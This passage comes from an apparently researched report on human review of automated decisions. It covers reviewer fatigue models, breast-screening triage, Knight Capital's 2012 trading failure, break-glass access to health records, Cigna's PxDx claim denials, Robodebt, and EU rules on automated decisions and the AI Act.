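Turan applied this to 125 actions that he had labelled by hand and that software had scored for risk. Actions with scores above a threshold went to the reviewer and the rest ran automatically. A dangerous action could get through because the software let it run or because the tired reviewer approved it. Turan then varied the threshold to find the share of actions to escalate that let the fewest dangerous ones through:

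| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's model, sending every action to a reviewer with a capacity of 25 lets 57% of dangerous actions through, compared with 42% when the software sends only 64% of actions. Turan says he assumed the fatigue curve, which makes reviewers less reliable with every extra case, and did not fit it to real people. Given that assumption, it is unsurprising that sending reviewers everything can backfire.

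Real reviewers' accuracy may follow a quite different curve from the one Turan assumes, which starts out perfect. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, which is below the level he assumes for an exhausted reviewer. In Cymek's blinded image search, people worked for about an hour without finding significantly fewer targets. Most of the 125 actions were also hard cases chosen deliberately, so the 64% doesn't show how many actions a company should escalate. To find its own figure, a company could plant errors at different points in a shift and see when reviewers start to catch fewer of them.

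The result also depends on the order of the cases. In the model, reviewing a harmless action does damage only by lowering the reviewer's reliability before she sees a dangerous one. If she saw the riskiest actions first, the extra cases would come at the end. She would still stop a fifth of the dangerous ones among them, so sending more could only help. An agent in the middle of a task can't easily wait while someone sorts its requests, but a lender with a backlog of refusals can have the most doubtful ones reviewed first.

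### Choosing what to review

Breast screening offers good field evidence for reviewing by risk. In Sweden's screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. MASAI, a randomised trial with about 106,000 women, compared this with having software score every scan first. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, high-risk scans still went to two readers, while scans of low or intermediate risk went to one. About 90% of scans had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That is 1.1 readings per scan instead of two, a reduction of 45%.

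Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, that the measured workload fell by 44% in a breast-screening trial of AI. Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. The AI group did not have more missed cancers, as 1.55 women per 1,000 had a cancer that came to light between screening rounds, compared with 1.76 in the standard group. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was the same in both groups. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

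We can't attribute the trial's results to better allocation of readers alone, because the software also gave the radiologists decision support as they read. The trial is strong evidence that a second reader adds little on low-risk scans when the first has software to help. But every scan still had at least one human reader, so the trial did not test leaving low-risk scans to the software alone, which is what most organisations mean when they propose to review only risky cases.

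Risk here should include the harm a mistake would do as well as its likelihood, and it makes sense to divide that risk by the time a case takes to review. Suppose one refusal has a 10% chance of being wrong and takes ten minutes to review, while another has a 4% chance and takes two minutes. If a mistake would be equally harmful in both, the reviewer should start with the second, because each minute spent on it is twice as likely to find an error.

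An organisation can also let the software decide the clear cases and send the unclear ones to people. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), the software produces a set of plausible answers for each case. The sets are designed to include the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. If the set contains exactly one answer, the software decides. If it contains both "repay" and "default", a person decides.

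When reviewers have too much to do, the design lowers the chosen rate, say from 95% to 90%. The sets shrink, so fewer contain two answers and fewer cases go to a person. Bartolucci and Vivo's overloaded reviewer similarly accepts more errors to reduce her workload when she raises her threshold, but she does it privately. With this design, a manager can see the rate and decide whether to accept more errors or pay for more reviewers.

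Both methods rely on the software to flag cases it may have wrong, but it can report just as much confidence when its inputs are false. In Allegheny County, the queries that returned zeros led to low scores for some high-risk families. A rule that sent staff only the high-scoring cases would have missed those families.

Random sampling is a poor way to find known kinds of error but can reveal faults that nobody expected. Suppose the 100 files nearest the lender's cut-off score contain 10 of the day's 20 wrong refusals. A person reviewing those files would see five times as many errors as one reviewing 100 files chosen at random. Now suppose a new fault causes another 10 wrong refusals a day, all far from the cut-off. Reviewers who look only near the cut-off will never see one. If the lender spends 80 of its 100 reviews near the cut-off and draws the other 20 at random from the remaining 920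 files, reviewers have an 89% chance of seeing at least one of the new errors within ten working days. If they recognise 60% of the errors they see, their chance of spotting at least one in that time is 73%. In exchange, they no longer read 20 of the files near the cut-off.

Batching changes when a person reviews cases, and it can be combined with any of these methods. Suppose 40 cases arrive evenly over an eight-hour day, and the reviewer can clear 10 an hour. If she takes them as they come, the simple formula gives an average delay of 12 minutes per case. If she starts on them all at the end of the day, the average is about six hours. Batching gives her fewer interruptions and lets her put the riskiest cases first and compare similar ones. Ten refusals of self-employed applicants might each look plausible alone but odd side by side. But she also has to check cases for four hours straight,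 and if all 40 appear on one screen, she may be tempted to approve them together. Batching therefore suits decisions that can wait until the next day, and only if someone limits the size of each batch.

An institution can also limit reviewers' total hours. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a cap, such as 100 hours a week, to prevent rushed reviews. This protects reviewers, but cases above the cap pile up and people wait longer. To control the backlog, the institution also has to limit submissions, which the proposal does by making them more costly when there are too many. A company with AI agents can do this more easily because it controls the agents and can have them start fewer tasks.

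### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

No human review queue can keep up with software that sends thousands of orders a second. In 2012, Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. For 45 minutes on 1 August that year, its software made trades that nobody wanted, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

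Knight had written new code for its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. Starting on 27 July, its technicians installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but one technician missed a server. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. When customers' orders with that signal reached the eighth server on 1 August, the server kept sending orders to the market without registering that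 the customers' orders were complete. The router produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

Staff had a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read messages of that type, and nobody acted on them. The market did not open until 9:30, so a person would have had ample time to investigate, but Knight had not assigned anyone to read the emails or set a rule for responding to them.

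Once the market opened, senior staff noticed a huge position building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the limit wasn't linked to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring screen raised no alarms, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect the router, and it went on trading while technicians tried to find the fault. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which left the old function active on those servers too, and the losses grew.

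The SEC concluded that a written procedure for "a simple double-check" could have revealed the server that was missing the code. A second person could do this check well, because anyone who compares the eight servers can see whether the code is there. Experiments on four-eyes checks suggest that a second technician might have been less thorough if she trusted the first. A short program could have made the same comparison. Much of the SEC's case concerned missing automatic limits, which would have stopped the orders without anyone having to step in.

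Knight had formal reviews of its controls, with written procedures and approval by senior staff. The reviews never covered the possibility that the router itself might malfunction. After a different error cost the firm nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, it fixed that problem without looking more widely. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under its rule on brokers' access to markets, according to the SEC's announcement (2013).

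The improvised repair shows a danger of ad hoc intervention under pressure. Knight urgently needed to stop the router, but the repair could have waited. A technician did not need to understand Power Peg to know that the firm was trading far beyond its limits. A rule made in advance could have let her disconnect the router at once and leave the diagnosis until no more money was at risk. Disconnecting it would also have forced Knight to turn away customers' legitimate orders, which is a reason to decide before an emergency when to disconnect.

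### Break-glass procedures

Hospitals have a standard way to allow immediate action in an emergency and review it later. Software normally stops staff from opening records they have no permission to see, but a break-glass procedure, named after the glass over a fire alarm, lets a clinician override that block. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* lists the usual conditions: a mandatory justification, an automatic log and a review afterwards. The clinician decides when to step in, as in an ad hoc check, but she leaves a record that someone else is supposed to examine.

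Patients Know Best's *Access a patient record in an emergency (Break the glass access)* describes how this works in its patient-record system. The clinician states that she needs access for the patient's safety, and the software warns her that it will log the event. She can then see the record until she logs out. The system emails the patient, if registered, and sends the organisation's privacy officer a report of every such access. *Break glass protection*, from the state of Victoria's Clinicians Health Channel, says that staff choose from set reasons, including an emergency or a supervisor's request, and are accountable whichever they choose. The Australian Digital Health Agency, which runs Australia's national system, My Health Record, says that emergency access there lasts for up to five days.

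The later review is the weak part. When the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) examined My Health Record in 2019, monthly use of the override had risen from 80 to 205 in eight months. Patients had set a restriction for the clinician to override in only 8.2% of cases, so most overrides were unnecessary. The agency running the system asked for a written explanation every time. Some providers never replied, and some replies pointed to a possible breach of the law, but the agency had not reported any of these cases to the privacy regulator. It had no documented procedure for handling the replies.

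That regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), later surveyed 300 clinics and pharmacies for *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system*. It chose them because the central log showed that each had used the override in 2022. Of those that responded, 65% said they had not used it that year, and the OAIC could tell they were wrong only because the log had recorded each use automatically. Only 28% said they made a record each time, and fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. Even among the 89 organisations with a policy on keeping such records, almost half admitted that they didn't keep them.

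Reviewing overrides afterwards also takes staff time, and there can be more overrides than staff have time to review. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff had used this kind of self-authorisation to open about half of 100,000 patient records. At five minutes each, checking 50,000 records would take more than 4,000 hours, or over two years of one person's work. An organisation with this many overrides could examine the most suspicious cases and a random sample of the rest, but it should also ask why its normal permissions fail so often.

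Delay in the normal procedure is one likely reason that staff bypass review. Many hospitals keep medicines in automated cabinets that release a drug only after a pharmacist has verified the prescription, unless a nurse uses an override. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, reports that staff often used overrides in cases that were not urgent, so no pharmacist verified the prescription first. Possible causes include queues at the cabinet and confusion about when staff may override. Suggested remedies include getting prescriptions written on time and requiring nurses to give the medical reason for each override, so that the hospital can find out why they bypass the pharmacist.

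## Who answers for a decision that a person checked?

If a nurse records her reason for overriding a medicine cabinet and the patient later has a bad reaction, the hospital can look up what she took and why. The patient's family will probably want more than that. They may ask who could have prevented the mistake and want that person to explain the decision.

A record can help people find out what happened, identify who had the power to change it, and require those people to justify what they did. But a decision log may be good enough for the hospital's own inquiry and still be almost no help to the family.

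### What a decision log must contain

| Purpose | What the log needs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what happened | The case as the reviewer saw it; the system's version, output and stated uncertainty; when the reviewer opened and closed the case; what she decided, including approvals | Nobody can tell whether she saw the error and missed it or never had it in front of her |
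| Identifying who could have changed it | The rule that sent the case to her or let it pass, and who set it; her name and powers; her workload that day; anyone who could overrule her | Blame falls on the last person to touch the case |
| Requiring a justification | The criteria in force; her reasons, written at the time; the organisation's reasons for using the system; the result of any appeal | The person affected gets a form letter |

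Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, ask for several of these items. They want a record, for every action an AI system takes, of the evidence it used, how uncertain it was at the time and which rule authorised the action. They also want reviewers in high-stakes work to explain decisions in their own words.

Memory misled the pilots in Skitka's research, but software can record most of what happened without it. Reasons are more useful if the reviewer writes them down before anyone knows how the case turned out.

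People more easily forget to record who had power over the decision. In Poland's employment service, a log of each adviser's overrides would have made some advisers look timid or lazy, even though their managers had forbidden them to override.

Someone outside the decision needs the right to ask for an explanation and the means to act on a bad one, because keeping a log doesn't force anyone to explain themselves. The agency running Australia's My Health Record had a log of emergency overrides and asked providers to explain them, but did little when providers ignored its requests.

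### Correct overrides that nobody learns from

When a check isn't recorded, the organisation has nothing to investigate if the check goes wrong, and it also loses information about the errors the check corrects. The loan officer in the earlier example sees 8 wrong refusals a day among the files she pulls, and corrects about 4 of them. Suppose she noted the reason for each correction in a few words, such as "misread self-employed income". After two weeks the lender would have more than 40 notes pointing to the same fault. Fixing that fault could prevent all 8 errors a day, including those she misses or can't get corrected, even when she is away.

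Allegheny County might have found the faulty database queries sooner if it had received a few dozen notes that a score looked far too low for the family's history.

Like the extra typing in Beck and colleagues' experiment, though, a long form for notes could discourage the overrides an organisation most wants to learn from. A reviewer may also keep quiet if she expects her notes to count against her, and she has some reason to expect this.

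### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can take the blame despite having had limited control over what it did. This protects the reputations of the technology and the organisation behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators thought there was too much water in the system and shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. But the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water there was, and the operators relied on a gauge that was misleading. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite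 repeated trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and was starting to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones. The two junior pilots had also spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft rather than flying by hand.

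Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made mistakes, but objects that public accounts stopped there. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians using it largely escaped blame. They could not see the fault, and by the time the press took notice, months of inquiries had traced it to the manufacturer's software. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely to form right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often such zones form.

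The Uber crash in Tempe fits the idea only in part. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator might face charges. Prosecutors later did not charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had more control than the word "crumple" implies, because she could probably have avoided or softened the collision if she had been watching the road instead of streaming a video. But Uber had removed the second operator, rarely checked its camera footage and built in a one-second delay before braking, and her guilt does not reduce its responsibility for those decisions.

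A system's design can also make its reviewers worse at spotting errors. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which AI systems that gave people direct answers led them to rely on the system more over time, and they then missed even obvious errors. Managers who choose such a system for its speed have some responsibility for what the reviewer misses. If the log contains only the reviewer's name and click, an investigator will find it hard to hold those managers to account.

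### Green's case against oversight requirements

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that the law encourages this shift of blame. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. None required an agency to test, before using an algorithm, whether its staff could oversee it.

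He says most research finds that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, since they follow bad advice and override good advice. He concludes that requiring human oversight makes a flawed algorithm look safe without making it safe. Officials can then promote the algorithm as more accurate than people and, when it fails, blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief said the technology had not failed and blamed a bad investigation. He had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective may well have been careless, but the chief and the companies selling the software had decided that detectives should use a tool with that error rate.

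Green also finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing. The court approved the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But if a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to show it to the judge.

He proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution, in two stages. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify it in writing. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the software was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how far it can trust the algorithm:

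- If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone.
- If it needs little judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm should do most of the work.
- In other cases people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

If people will work with the software, the agency would have to show by experiment that they can oversee it, testing members of the public first and then the staff who will do the job. It would also have to say how it will keep monitoring them. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the report, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green's model for local government is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

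### What Green's proposal could miss

Perhaps the best reply to Green is that nobody can test in advance for a fault nobody has imagined. An experiment with hotline workers in Allegheny County would presumably have used correctly calculated scores, because nobody expected the database fault. Once the tool was running, the workers made up for some of the wrong scores. Green acknowledges that result but treats it as an exception to the general evidence.

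His proposal also places the burden of proof only on using the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues found that nine in ten bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Under his default, a court that could not yet show that its judges used the score well would leave them to decide without it, and would not need evidence that unaided judges do any better.

Institutions can also approve decisions without examining them, and formal reviews at Knight Capital and NASA did not prevent disaster. Officials could sign a long written justification just because their colleagues have signed it. Public approval makes this less likely, but few residents will read a technical report on a risk score.

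None of this justifies a law that requires only that a person be present, but Green does not want to remove people from decisions. He thinks better training and design may improve oversight, and mentions having reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's answer. Approval in advance identifies the officials who chose the system and makes them give reasons, while a person who reviews individual cases can help someone the system has recently treated wrongly. An agency needs both safeguards if it can't rule out unexpected faults.

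### Cigna's signatures

Cigna is an American health insurer that covers or administers plans for 18 million people. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two news organisations, reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It compares the test or treatment on a bill with a list of the illnesses for which Cigna covers it. If they don't match, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denial.

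According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 50,000 hours if they had spent ten minutes on each claim. One former Cigna doctor said 50 denials took ten seconds. "We literally click and submit," the doctor said. Former employees said the doctors did not see patient records.

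Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in one patient, a doctor named Nick van Terheyden. The medical director who signed the denial letter had denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary and Cigna paid.

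Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to deny 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Many patients will pay a bill of that size rather than appeal.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, that doctors did not reject claims without examining them, and that the reviews came after the care, so nobody lost treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing with statements from both sides of a lawsuit, Cigna said that the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate and that doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It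 also said that the letters gave reasons and explained how to appeal, and that its doctors would reverse a denial if they received evidence that the service was necessary. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an "algorithm".

This defence has some merit. Checking whether two codes match takes no medical judgement, so if the list is sound and the codes are right, a doctor who spent ten minutes on the claim might add little. But that justifies the list and makes the doctor's signature look unnecessary. In that case, the people who wrote the list and decided what to add to it should answer for these denials, and their names were not on the letters.

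Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, alleging that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that medical directors did decide, using PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that a plan with those words does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the allegations are true, so he made no finding about how Cigna's doctors worked. He dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified terms in their plans that entitled them to the money.

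Cigna said that every PxDx denial produces a particular kind of letter, and that it had no such letter on file for three of the six patients suing over the system. Those three had no evidence to the contrary, so the judge dismissed their claims about PxDx. A patient who wants to challenge an automated denial may first have to prove that one took place, using records that the insurer keeps.

The case was still far from trial in the latest filings. In August 2026 the two sides agreed in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) to drop another patient from the case, which left two. Later that month they reported in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and proposed that arguments about whether the patients can represent a wider class run until March 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

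*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the experience of Debby Day, a Cigna medical director who handled cases that nurses had marked for denial or were unsure about. Day said that the nurses' files increasingly contained errors. In one, which she corrected, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day was slower than many colleagues, and said that in late 2020 her bosses told her to speed up or risk losing her job. Cigna logged how long doctors took, and Day said that speed affected raises and bonuses. Managed Healthcare Executive reported that Cigna said it did not use the resulting scores to track individual doctors. If Day is right, Cigna could have used its data to find reviews that were too quick, but instead used it to discourage slow ones.

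### Robodebt's missing check

Cigna kept a doctor's signature on each denial. Australia's government, by contrast, took people out of most of the work of deciding whether someone owed money for overpaid welfare benefits. Its recovery scheme began as a pilot in 2015 and became known as Robodebt.

Robodebt compared the earnings people had reported to the benefits agency with annual figures from the tax office. Previously, a compliance officer investigated mismatches and could ask the employer for payroll records. Under Robodebt, software sent the person a request for an explanation. If she did not reply, or could not find payslips that were sometimes years old, the software spread her annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

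Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, so averaging annual income could produce a debt that the person didn't owe. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her annual total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 every fortnight she was unemployed. An officer who looked at her payslips would have seen the mistake at once.

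The government used the scheme to unlawfully claim about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people. In its 2023 report, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm. Recipients were left to check the claims themselves, and many were poor or ill and did not know how the software had calculated the amount. Green similarly objects to laws that offer human review only on request, because they leave the injured person to find the error and complain.

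The scheme had no reviewer to blame, but the people in charge were still slow to answer for it. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this kind of averaging did not fit the law, but the proposal to Cabinet the next year left out that advice. Frontline staff warned managers that the debts were wrong. In 2017, members of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging did not prove a debt, but the department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. Those rulings were not public, so other recipients could not rely on them. The government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone only in late 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

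The commission had extensive records on Robodebt and could reconstruct who had known what. But no one had both the power to stop the scheme and a duty to act on the warnings. The commission recommended a body to monitor and audit automated government decisions, and said the rules and algorithms behind them should be open to independent scrutiny. This is close to Green's idea of institutional oversight, although an auditor would examine a system already running.

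### Is a hollow review worse than an informal check?

A review in which someone signs without looking is usually worse than an honest informal check. It catches almost nothing, while a curious loan officer checking informally catches a few errors. Unlike an informal check, it also misleads people. A patient who sees a doctor's signature may reasonably conclude that a doctor has considered her case and that an appeal is hopeless. Managers and regulators may see no need for a better check because one appears to exist.

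Even when a structured review is perfunctory, it can leave records that show this. Journalists could report on PxDx because Cigna had counted denials and timed its doctors. If those doctors had instead glanced at a few claims when they felt like it, nobody could have worked out how many they had skipped. These records help only if an auditor, a court or a journalist sees them. Until then, the patients are worse off than if Cigna had told them that software had made the decision.

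Override rates can expose a hollow review when there is an independent estimate of how often the system is wrong. Reviewers can't correct more errors than the number of decisions they override, so:

highest possible catch rate = override rate ÷ system's error rate

If an audit finds that 3% of proposed denials are wrong, and doctors overturn 0.1% of all proposed denials, they are catching at most one error in 30. They may be catching fewer, because some of the denials they overturned may have been correct. This calculation can't be done for PxDx from the published figures, because they count only the denials that doctors signed, not the ones they refused to sign.

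An auditor can use review times without estimating the error rate, but has to know what the reviewer was supposed to examine. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, though someone might compare two codes in that time. The auditor also needs a time for each case, because a reviewer could leave a batch of 50 open for an hour and click once at the end. Long review times are only weak evidence of a careful check, since people can take their time and still miss defects, as in the circuit-board experiment.

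Reversals on appeal show how decisions hold up under proper review, but the people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, 50 patients appeal and 30 of them win. The 60% reversal rate may be high because only patients with strong cases appealed. The appeals show that about 3% of all the denials were wrong, but they don't show how many of the 950 uncontested denials were. To estimate that, the insurer could give a random 200 of the 950 the same independent review. If 20 of them are wrong, there are probably about 95 wrong denials among the uncontested claims, about three times as many as the appeals uncovered.

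Who decides an appeal also matters. Van Terheyden lost when another Cigna doctor reviewed his claim and won when an outsider did, so a regulator should count internal and external reversals separately and require organisations to publish the reasons for external ones. If the tribunal's 2017 rulings had been published, Robodebt's recipients could have used them two years before the government gave up averaging.

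## What do European and British rules require of a human check?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Someone in the EU who received a debt notice like Robodebt's could object that no person had decided she owed the money. The EU's newer AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems and the people who oversee them. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules.

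### The word "solely"

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces Article 22 to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging people's behaviour based on automated processing alone. Under Article 22, an organisation can leave a significant decision to software only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must also let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

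Article 22 does not apply if a human takes a meaningful part in the decision. Organisations therefore have a reason to add a human check, even a cursory one. The lender in the earlier example would need about 167 hours of staff time a day to spend ten minutes on each of its 1,000 applications. Spending five seconds on each would take about 83 minutes. If nobody questioned the five-second checks, the lender would avoid Article 22 with less than 1% of the staff time needed for a proper review.

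The 2017 guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require meaningful human involvement, so merely approving a system's output does not take a decision outside Article 22. But an applicant who is refused can't see how long anyone spent on her file. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a person really made a decision. The public learned that Cigna's reviewers spent 1.2 seconds per claim only from internal documents.

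Article 22 also applies to each decision separately, which can conflict with catching as many errors as possible. The loan officer who pulls 25 suspicious refusals a day corrects four times as many errors as reviewing the random sample would, but software alone still decides all the other applications. A lender that cared only about complying with Article 22 would have its reviewers spend a little time on every file.

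### Uber, Ola and SCHUFA

Courts have looked at what the human reviewer actually did. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on lawsuits drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions. The court found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as automated decisions. A lower court had found in 2021 that no person was involved when Ola docked drivers' pay for rides it considered invalid. The appeal court ordered Ola to explain how it used fraud scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions.

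The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders a score predicting whether someone will repay. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment as applying even when someone at the lender has real power to decide otherwise. On that reading, giving a reviewer authority is not enough if the score determines the outcome in practice.

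This closes an obvious loophole, but it can still be hard to show whether reviewers use their own judgement. If a bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, its reviewers may be deferring to the score, or they may be examining each file and agreeing with an accurate score, and the decisions look the same from outside. In February 2025 the same court gave applicants some help by ruling that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. According to Rijo, a company that considers these a trade secret must put that claim to a regulator or court rather than simply refuse to answer.

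The largest fine so far for breaching Article 22 seems to be Uber's. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 for breaching Article 22 and not telling drivers enough about profiling (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, describes it as the second-largest fine under European privacy law.

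The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber's software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. No person reviewed these decisions, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Uber has appealed.

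The fine shows how large the penalty for having no reviewer can be, but it is little help in judging the penalty for having a token one. The Amsterdam rulings are a better guide to that, though they concerned only a few drivers. The fine also came four years after the period it covered, which is a long time for a driver without an account to wait.

### The AI Act's duties

The AI Act applies its strictest rules to high-risk systems, including many used for credit scoring, hiring, education and public services. It divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it.

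Article 12 requires providers to build high-risk systems that record events automatically. For most of these systems, the logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works, but the Act does not explicitly require them to show what a reviewer saw or did, or why. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs for at least six months, which may be too short for someone who contests a decision. The Cigna patient with the $350 blood test waited seven months for an outside reviewer to find in his favour.

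Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. But the article does not require a person to review every decision. A lender could comply by having a person approve each refusal, or by giving a supervisor a way to intervene.

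Deployers must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights. A Polish employment office that forbade its advisers to override the algorithm would find it hard to show that they had the necessary authority. The Act thus covers who the reviewer is and what she may do, but mostly lets the deployer decide which cases she sees and what criteria she uses to judge them.

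The EU AI Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, and the log must identify them. Like other four-eyes checks where either person can object, this should stop more false matches but also reject more correct ones, which seems a reasonable trade-off for avoiding wrongful arrests. The two people may still make the same mistake when they compare the same photographs.

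However, EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Police and border authorities have some of the strongest reasons to use these systems, and the wrongful arrest in Detroit shows how serious a mistake can be.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for stand-alone high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the changes. The official text on EUR-Lex sets two new dates:

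- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring
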